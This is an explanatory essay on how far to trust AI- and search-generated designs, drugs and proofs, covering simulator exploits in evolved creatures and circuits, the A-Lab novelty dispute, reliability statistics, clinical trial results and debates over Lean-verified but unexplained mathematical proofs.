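In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim. The simulator used Euler's method, and its numerical errors gave free energy to creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search produced tiny creatures whose feet sank into the ground between time steps. Each time, the simulator pushed the feet back out, so the creatures vibrated across the floor.

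Robert Feldt used a similar method in 1997 to design a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck, and it almost immediately produced designs with nearly perfect scores. These designs created forces too large for the computer to store, so the values wrapped around to zero and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

Fixing one error in a model may lead the search to another. William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next result broke a different law of physics. The physicists then gave up on the collaboration.

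Some absurd designs come from a gap in the specification, which a more accurate simulator would not fix. One program designed a lens system that met every written requirement and scored twice as well as the best known solutions, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had set a maximum thickness.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories do not show how often such failures happen. But a stronger search will probably produce more of them. Suppose one heat exchanger design in a million triggers a bug that makes the chip look 40 degrees cooler than it would be. An engineer who tries 20 designs will almost certainly not see the bug, but a program that tries ten million will find about ten such designs and probably rank them at the top.

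Small random errors also create a bias when a search picks the design with the best simulated result. Suppose 1,000 designs would all keep the chip at exactly 80 degrees, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The search will pick the design whose temperature the simulator underestimates most, which will appear to run at about 76.8 degrees. With a million designs, the best will appear to run at about 75.1.

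The best remedy is to test the winning design with a method the search didn't use, like a held-out test for an economic model. A second simulator with independent errors would, on average, bring the estimate for that design back to 80 degrees. But if the optimiser also uses the second simulator's scores, it can start to exploit the errors of both.

### Radio chips from Princeton

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones and car radars. They contain small metal structures that guide the signals. Engineers usually build these structures from familiar elements such as coils and straight lines, but Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University lets a program choose almost any flat shape.

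*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes one of the group's early results. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a metal shape passes and reflects signals at each frequency. Such a network, called a surrogate, is much faster than a full electromagnetic simulation, so a search can try far more shapes. The search produced a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" structure for the output of an amplifier. The amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts across frequencies from 30 to 94 gigahertz, with an efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent.

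Sengupta told The Engineer (*AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*) that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Reports differ on how much better. According to Electronics For You, the manufactured circuits matched engineers' designs and in some cases outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, claims that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The more modest claim is safer, because an amplifier that leads on one of these measures may trail on another.

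The group has since automated more of the work. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) presents a system that takes a chip's specification, chooses the circuit and metal shapes, and produces a layout ready for manufacture. The paper includes measurements of finished chips. In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million for this kind of work. A 2026 conference paper from the group, cited in *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026), presents a method that lets the designer choose a style anywhere from "Classical" to "Non-Intuitive".

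Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) also used this approach in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*. They designed a filter meant to pass low frequencies and block high ones. They divided its surface into a 13 by 13 grid of squares, each either metal or empty, which allows about 7 × 10⁵⁰ patterns. They trained a surrogate on 100,000 simulated patterns, plus rotated and mirrored copies, and used it to search for a good design.

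They then built the filter, and the measurements agreed closely with the simulation. The filter passes at least 92 per cent of the signal's power at frequencies up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1 per cent above 9.5 gigahertz. The team also mapped the electric field by moving a probe made mostly of glass over the filter. At low frequencies, the signal followed a continuous metal path from input to output. Near the frequency where the filter starts to block the signal, the field looked somewhat like that of a well-known type of filter made from parallel lines. The map provides additional evidence because a design with the right outputs could still have worked in a way that the simulator got wrong.

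A surrogate needs its own check, because the search can exploit its errors too. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) reruns its surrogate's antenna designs in a full electromagnetic simulator and finds good agreement. This supports the surrogate, but a mistake in the full simulator would affect both results, since the surrogate was trained on that simulator's output.

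### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. The US observatory LIGO detects them by comparing laser beams that travel along two 4-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), a program called Urania searched for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors.

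Urania starts with a large grid of mirrors, beam splitters and light sources, and adjusts their properties. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so a gradual search can turn one layout into another. Finesse, a simulator widely used in the field, calculates how faint a wave each layout could detect. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found more than 50 layouts that beat LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers first optimised Voyager's settings for each task.

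The best design for studying the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager. It could therefore observe such events about 4.1 times as far away, in a volume about 69 times as large. *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Caltech Experimental Gravity, the Caltech group involved, gives a lower figure for the volume, about 50 times.

The search also exploited a weakness in the test. Urania scores each design at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, Urania found designs whose sensitivity peaked very narrowly at exactly the tested frequencies and which performed poorly between them. Spacing the frequencies more closely removed the problem, much as a finer grid does for the heat exchanger.

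The main comparisons included quantum noise and laser fluctuations, but not thermal noise, the random motion of the mirrors' coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs after the search, it was unacceptably high in those with short gaps between mirrors. They raised the minimum gap from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise, and optimised the designs again. The design for general use still needs better coatings to achieve its full advantage at low frequencies.

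The calculation leaves out other effects. The Caltech page lists noise from the systems that keep the mirrors aligned and instabilities caused by light pushing on the mirrors. According to the page, including such effects might change which designs are best. It also states that some beam splitters would need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1 per cent.

Krenn and colleagues built none of these detectors, and later work has focused on faster searches. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025), a neural network is trained to imitate Finesse. Finesse then checks the designs that the network rates highest, and the results become new training data. Five rounds of this correct many of the network's errors. For the largest grid tested, the method reached a target sensitivity in about three and a half hours, compared with 32 hours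 using Finesse alone. Because the network is trained on Finesse's results, it will also learn any errors in Finesse.

In 2026 *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) extended the search to whole networks of detectors, again in simulation.

LIGO has already tried a different kind of AI design, a control algorithm called Deep Loop Shaping, on its real mirrors. It reports that the algorithm, which is still a proof of concept, reduced the mirrors' unwanted motion 30 to 100 times more than traditional methods alone. The researchers could test it by running new software on an existing detector. Testing one of Urania's layouts would mean installing and aligning new optics, although Krenn and colleagues expect that most of the layouts would not require extreme changes to LIGO's sites.

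## How much physical testing does a new design need?

If a simulator treats a heat exchanger's rough channel walls as smooth, every run will repeat that mistake. But when the manufacturer builds the exchanger and pumps coolant through it, the roughness affects the flow. A physical test doesn't depend on anyone's model of the design, so it can expose a problem that nobody thought to look for.

The test still has a trusted base. The thermometer has to be accurate, the heater has to supply the full 500 watts, and the prototype has to resemble the exchangers that customers will buy. One prototype that runs well for a day shows that the design can work, but not how often it will fail.

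### Trials without a failure

Suppose 1 per cent of the exchangers leak when first filled. The chance that 300 in a row don't leak is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if the manufacturer fills 300 exchangers and none leaks, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is below 1 per cent.

If none of *n* trials fails, the highest plausible failure rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 10 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim of under 0.1 per cent. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so 300 trials with one failure support only a claim of under 1.6 per cent.

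The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If all 300 exchangers were made from one unusually good batch of metal, testing them is closer to running one independent trial than 300. Short tests can also miss failures caused by wear. Running 300 exchangers for a week adds up to nearly six years of operation, but if the metal cracks after two months of heating and cooling, none of them has run long enough to crack.

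At a confidence level of 95 per cent, a faulty design can also pass by chance. A design that leaks 1 per cent of the time will pass the 300-trial test one time in 20. If an AI system proposes 100 such designs and the manufacturer tests them all, about five will pass.

### One failure in a billion hours

For some products, a failure rate of 1 per cent is far too high. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

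By the rule of three, confirming the rate would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met it, testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

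Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for someone who starts with no knowledge of the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of a thousand more, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more.

Testers can sometimes save time by running a system faster than its users would. In an example from Butler and Finelli, where each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is 16 days for a program that normally receives one input a month, but over a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. A heat exchanger is harder to test quickly. The manufacturer can heat and cool it every few minutes instead of every few hours, but this is informative only if fast cycles damage the metal in the same way as slow ones.

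### Other grounds for confidence

Engineers build things that almost never fail, and they trust these designs long before anyone has observed a billion hours of use. Most of that trust comes from what the engineers knew before testing.

Known physics reduces the amount of testing a new design needs. If a heat exchanger is made of copper, published measurements already show how copper conducts heat and how it cracks under repeated strain. A safety margin reduces the testing further. An exchanger that keeps a chip below 80 degrees at 700 watts will almost certainly do so at 500, because less heat is easier to remove. This reasoning rarely works for software, which tends to fail on a particular combination of events rather than under a heavy load.

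Tests of the parts help too, since the pump and the joints may already have years of records. But calculating the reliability of the whole from its parts often requires assuming that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli show that this assumption can cause large errors. Suppose two controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If a shared mistake makes them fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Two controllers designed by the same AI model may well have even more mistakes in common.

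The manufacturer can also introduce the exchanger gradually, first in 100 computers and then in 10,000. If those 10,000 run for a year without a failure, they will have accumulated 88 million hours of use, which is evidence that the failure rate is below one in 29 million hours. If each new version differs only slightly from the last, some of this record still applies, although strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another.

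A design method's past successes give only limited assurance that its next design will work. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone with no other information should give the next attempt a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If an AI system's first ten exchangers all worked, the probability for the eleventh would be 11/12, or 92 per cent, and only if it resembles the first ten.

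They conclude that even all this evidence could not establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours for complex software. It is more practical to design the system so that its software doesn't need such a low rate. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The manufacturer could similarly fit a simple switch that cuts the power if the chip overheats.

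### Thompson's circuit

A search can exploit the conditions of a physical test, much as it can exploit errors in a simulator. In the classic example, from the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex took a chip that software can rewire and had a program search for a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells but no clock. This looked nearly impossible, because each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones change.

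*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the search, which started with 50 random circuits, each specified by 1,800 bits. The program loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played ten bursts of sound, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then bred the next 50 circuits from the current ones, favouring those with larger differences, and added random changes. After about 4,100 generations it had a circuit whose output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

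Thompson fixed the cells' outputs at constant values to find out which cells mattered. Only 32 of the 100 were needed. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of these severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggests that they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic effects on their neighbours, both of which an ordinary logic-gate simulator would leave out.

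The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range the chip had been through during the search. It began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, though another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. The 1997 paper reports no test on a second chip, although popular accounts often say the circuit failed on every other chip. Thompson did expect trouble on other chips, and planned to score future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

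The surroundings can become part of a design too. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar search, meant to produce an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits was in fact a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

Familiar designs need fewer tests because engineers have limited what can affect them. As Thompson explains, conventional designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, so that people can understand each one. Test results for an ordinary circuit therefore apply fairly well to other chips and other rooms. With an unfamiliar design, nobody knows which conditions matter. For the branching heat exchanger, the manufacturer would probably learn more from 30 trials in each of ten settings, with different coolants, room temperatures and batches of metal, than from 300 trials in one setting.

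### The A-Lab's new compounds

A test can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing, which was the central issue in a dispute about new materials. The A-Lab at Berkeley runs itself. AI chooses compounds and recipes, a robot arm mixes and heats the powders, and X-ray diffraction identifies the result from the angles at which the crystal scatters X-rays (Helix, 2026). In 2023 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted (71 per cent).

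Chemists objected almost immediately. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 41 compounds, plus two more made with human help, and concluded that none was new. It argues that the software had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

About two-thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds it was trying to make. In a disordered crystal, different elements occupy the same kind of site at random, as sodium and potassium can when sodium chloride and potassium chloride form one crystal. If the two metals sat in a regular pattern, the crystal would be a different compound. X-ray diffraction may be unable to tell the ordered and disordered versions apart if the atoms have similar numbers of electrons.

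A good match between the measured pattern and the predicted compound is weak evidence that the compound is new. Leeman and colleagues argue that a claim of novelty needs a test that it could fail. If a chemist heats elements X, Y and Z to make XYZ, the chemist should check whether XY, XZ, YZ or leftover ingredients would explain the pattern. Concluding that the sample contains a new compound is reasonable only if these known materials explain the pattern less well.

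Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023, accepting that a person could analyse the samples better but saying that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, according to Chemistry World. The team later published a correction in Nature and changed "novel" in the paper's title to "inorganic". *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive, which lowers the success rate to about 62 per cent of the original targets.

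The correction withdraws the claim that had attracted the most attention. It doesn't settle the dispute over identification, because the critics thought most of the compounds had been misidentified and the team stands by 36. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis, but it used the same diffraction patterns. A separate laboratory could remake the disputed compounds and examine them with a method more sensitive to atomic order. The original paper rightly reported its 17 failures along with its successes, which made it possible to calculate a success rate.

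### Designed proteins

Protein designers can test many more candidates, because making a small protein is cheap. A common task is to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. A 2025 paper on BindCraft, an open-source design program, reported that between 10 and 100 per cent of the program's designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target.

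Antibodies are harder to design. Also in 2025, the company Chai Discovery tested its model Chai-2 on 52 targets, with at most 20 designs for each. About 16 per cent of the designs bound, and half of the targets got at least one binder. If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, 20 designs would include at least one binder for 97 per cent of targets. The actual figure was much lower, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain targets. A 16 per cent success rate therefore doesn't mean that 20 attempts will almost certainly be enough for a new target.

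These rates also depend on what the researchers count. A design program usually generates many more candidates than anyone makes and discards those with poor computed scores, so the rate covers only the remaining designs. "Works" here means that the protein sticks to its target in a laboratory test, whereas a medicine also has to be safe and reach the right part of the body.

The test can produce false positives, which matter most when real binders are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 designs bind, a test that wrongly passes 1 per cent of the others will add about 10 false binders. A second test that makes independent mistakes would remove nearly all of the false ones. Researchers can also run a control by changing the part of the protein that the model predicts will touch the target. If the prediction is right, this change should stop the binding. A protein that still binds probably sticks to many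 molecules, not specifically to the target.

### Rentosertib

Drug trials take much longer, but they have the strictest rules. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the early work, including animal studies and a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

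AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the first randomised results in patients. The trial randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. One measure was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among the 17 on the placebo.

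The placebo group makes these numbers useful, because lung function varies from one test to the next and some patients would have improved anyway. But the groups were very small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug, and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference between the groups of anywhere from about −10 to 250 millilitres. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* takes about 80 millilitres as the smallest change that matters to patients, so the true effect could be large, too small to matter, or zero.

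The 98.4 figure also comes from the dose group with the best-looking result of the three. Another group took the same daily total in two doses of 30 milligrams. Insilico reports that the effect increased with the dose, which would make luck a less likely explanation, but three groups of 18 are too small to establish a trend with much confidence.

The trial mainly tested safety, and the company reports that the trial met that goal. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with 3 of 17 on the placebo. A gap of that size could easily come from chance or from a real harm.

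A larger trial, again with a placebo group, is now under way and will enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Its main measure is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, so full results cannot arrive before the autumn of 2027. The company has already chosen the once-daily regimen, without using data from these patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a plan for a separate American trial in 60 adults.

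Even 320 patients is modest for this disease. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a trial of another drug, admilparant, in about 1,255 adults. The lower dose produced a statistically significant benefit after a year, but the higher dose did not. The higher dose may be less effective, or the difference may be due to chance. The company had not yet released the figures needed to judge.

AI has shortened the path to such trials far more than the trials themselves. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company's fastest programmes have produced a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that development then moves at the industry's usual pace.

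### The best of thousands

Picking the best of many measured designs creates the same bias as picking the best of many simulated ones. In an extreme case, Thompson's first generation, the highest-scoring of the 50 random circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever the input and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise.

In most searches, the design that tests best is partly good and partly lucky. Suppose a workshop prints 1,000 heat exchangers of different shapes for cooling a chip. The true chip temperatures average 80 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the measurements have random errors with the same standard deviation. The lowest measured temperature will be about 75.4 degrees, but the true temperature with that exchanger will be about 77.7 on average, so half of its apparent advantage comes from measurement error.

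As with an economic model, the remedy is to test the winner on fresh data. The workshop should measure the chosen exchanger again and report only the new figure, because averaging it with the old one would bring back some of the luck. If the workshop retests the best 20 and picks a new winner from those results, the winner's figure will again slightly overstate its performance, so the workshop will need to test the final choice once more.

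Repeating a measurement in the same workshop reduces random errors but not systematic ones. A heater that supplies 450 watts instead of 500 will make the exchanger look better than it is in every test. A different laboratory, with its own instruments and its own copy of the design, is much less likely to repeat that error. It might also notice that the design, like Thompson's circuit, depends on something peculiar to the place where it was developed.

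Readers can allow for selection only if they know how many designs the developers tested. "Our exchanger passed 300 trials without a leak" is good evidence if the manufacturer tested only that design, but weak evidence if it tested 100 designs and reported one that passed.

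## Must a result be understood before it is relied on?

A manufacturer can reasonably trust a heat exchanger that has passed enough independent tests, even if nobody can explain why its channels branch as they do. Similarly, in late November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that several kernels had accepted but nobody could explain in full. They disagreed about how much the missing explanation mattered.

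### Using a theorem without understanding its proof

Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". A formal proof provides that reliability whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof as correct a day after its release and left its new ideas for mathematicians to explain later. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers Lean certification a much higher standard than journals normally demand.

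An old test for prime numbers shows how a theorem can be useful to people who have never studied its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test that is always correct if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The test checks whether a number *n* is composite by doing a short calculation with each of many smaller numbers, called bases. Eric Bach later showed that, under the hypothesis, every composite *n* has at least one base below 2(ln *n*)² that shows it is composite. For a 600-digit number, that is at most about 3.8 million bases to try. Before November, a programmer who tried them all and found none that showed *n* was composite could conclude only that *n* was prime if the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's theorems cover the L-functions that this argument needs, so the programmer can now conclude that *n* is prime without assuming the hypothesis.

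In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn doubts that usefulness can be separated from understanding in this way. He argues that people who lack a crucial piece of understanding cannot work out what they need to know. The programmer, for instance, has to know that Miller's test depends on Dirichlet L-functions as well as the zeta function.

But that requires understanding the statement and its consequences, not the proof. Number theorists have spent more than a century working out what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody has proved it. Cohn's objection is stronger for a theorem that nobody had conjectured, because nobody will have worked out its consequences.

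### Theorems as a means to understanding

In the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued, partly from his own career, that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. In the 1970s he rapidly proved major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. He thought this was partly because few readers had the background to follow his papers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining his ideas, and many others joined in.

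Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes a later remark of Thurston's: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis's example is a favourite theorem from an old preprint, which was "shockingly easy" to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing definitions that made it easy to express. Bessis later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, but the prestige came from the solution. *The fall of the theorem economy* argues that this was the general rule, and that mathematicians created value by introducing concepts but could earn a living only from theorems.

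AI threatens this arrangement because it can produce theorems without anyone learning the concepts. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for understanding, and a less valuable one when machines produce them. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners say that AI companies harm mathematics by using its open problems as a benchmark. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI might "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess. On Thurston's view, AI could not solve mathematics by supplying answers alone.

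Understanding is hard to measure, however. People can feel that they understand an argument that is wrong, and a fluent explanation from an AI system could easily give them that feeling. Thurston's side can reply that we should judge understanding by what people can do with an argument. Alon and colleagues, for example, understood the unit-distance disproof well enough to simplify it. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, suggests measuring how much later work uses an idea. This is harder to fake, but it may take decades to observe.

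### Tao's ordering

On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were:

1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time with no outside force.
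2. Alpöge and Buckmaster had a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The strategy was broadly clear, but the paper needed more work to become a properly written proof.
3. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

The order of the three results shows how much work remains before other mathematicians can use the ideas. It is a poor guide to which result is most likely to be true, because all three came with Lean proofs.

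Aaronson (2026) drew the same distinction that day in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Aaronson bet that the proof would stand, but wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which would probably take years. Torres summarises a similar prediction by Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, that mathematicians would probably accept a verified proof before anyone understood it.

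### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand configurations, which a computer checked. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that no mathematician had worked through the whole proof, or could. People accepted the computer's part because they trusted the machine and its program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical.

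Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected in 1980 that mathematics had always been partly empirical. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also trusts that their attention did not slip. A defender of Tymoczko can answer that another person can repeat the multiplication, while nobody could repeat Appel and Haken's computation by hand.

Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. Readers no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's special-purpose programs, but they still had to trust Coq's kernel and the computer running it. The evidence is therefore still empirical in Tymoczko's sense, though people can test it much more thoroughly. Thurston thought the original controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and came from people's desire to understand why it was true.

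### Proof as a social process

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the theorem elsewhere, finding errors along the way. The three doubted that people could come to trust formal proofs about software in this way, because nobody would want to read them. In their example, a programmer gives a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

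The main weakness of this argument is that a kernel applies the same checks to line 19,000 as to line 1, while human readers get bored. The social process has moved to what a kernel cannot check, such as the definitions and the kernel itself. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's archive, and experts had examined its main definition long before. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could still reply that few theorems are famous enough to attract dozens of volunteers.

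### Trusting a process because of its record

Most people trust their eyesight without knowing how it works. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot explain that process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended this idea in 2018 to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, bases trust on verification and validation, whether the result still holds when the model changes, the method's past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

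Aaronson appeals to a record of this kind. By 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn. About 250 theorems in OpenAI's October release had Lean code for their main result. If those were a random sample and none was false, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.2 per cent. But the record includes only failures that someone noticed, and hardly anyone has studied most of these proofs. July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture also passed Lean's kernel, so it belongs in the record as a failure unless we count it as a demonstration of a bug.

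The main objection to reliabilism is that it is often unclear which track record counts. An AI reviewer may be excellent on competition problems and poor on research papers. A reliabilist can reply that we should use the record on the most similar tasks. This works well for a kernel, which applies the same rules to every proof, but less well for a simulator that is used on an unusual design when its past successes all involved ordinary heat exchangers.

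### What understanding adds in mathematics

Understanding a proof may help researchers solve other problems, even though it does not make the theorem any truer. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for years on the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof of it with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages in which Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, calls the proof's central construction "alien craziness" and says the paper is impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural construction. Such a proof would not make the theorem more certain, but researchers could probably adapt it more easily.

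### What it adds in economics

In economics, understanding a model helps to show when it will stop holding. Suppose a town's only hospital earns $30 an hour from each nurse's work. To attract *L* nurses, it must pay each of them 10 + *L*/10 dollars an hour. Its hourly profit is 20*L* − *L*²/10, which is highest when it hires 100 nurses at $20 an hour.

A minimum wage of $22 attracts 120 nurses, and the hospital hires them all because it makes $8 an hour on each. At $25 it hires 150, and at $29 it hires 190. An AI system given only these wages and hiring numbers would find that each extra dollar adds ten nurses and predict 210 nurses at $31. But at $31 the hospital would lose a dollar an hour on every nurse, so it would hire none.

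The existing data give no sign of this. An economist who knows why employment rose can ask how much a nurse's work is worth, and will know to look again if a second hospital opens. This knowledge also helps the economist address the Lucas critique, because it shows which expectations a new policy might change.

### What it adds in engineering

An engineer who understands a design knows which untested conditions are likely to be dangerous. Suppose the branching heat exchanger works well because its channels make the water turbulent, which mixes warm water near the metal with cooler water further away. Turbulence depends on the flow's Reynolds number, which rises with speed and falls with viscosity. In an ordinary pipe, turbulence usually dies out below a Reynolds number of about 2,300.

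If the manufacturer ran its tests at a Reynolds number of 4,000, the exchanger would pass every test. A customer in a cold country might then add antifreeze, which can make the coolant three times as viscous. At the same speed, the Reynolds number would fall to about 1,300, the flow would become smooth, and the chip could overheat. An engineer who knew about the turbulence would test antifreeze first. Nobody understood Thompson's circuit that well, so its dependence on temperature had to be found by trial.

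In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) also sees a practical role for understanding in advancing and aligning the real-world applications of mathematics, and wants AI tools to support that role.

### Does understanding catch errors?

It would be another strong reason to insist on understanding if it also caught mistakes that other checks miss. The historical record is mixed.

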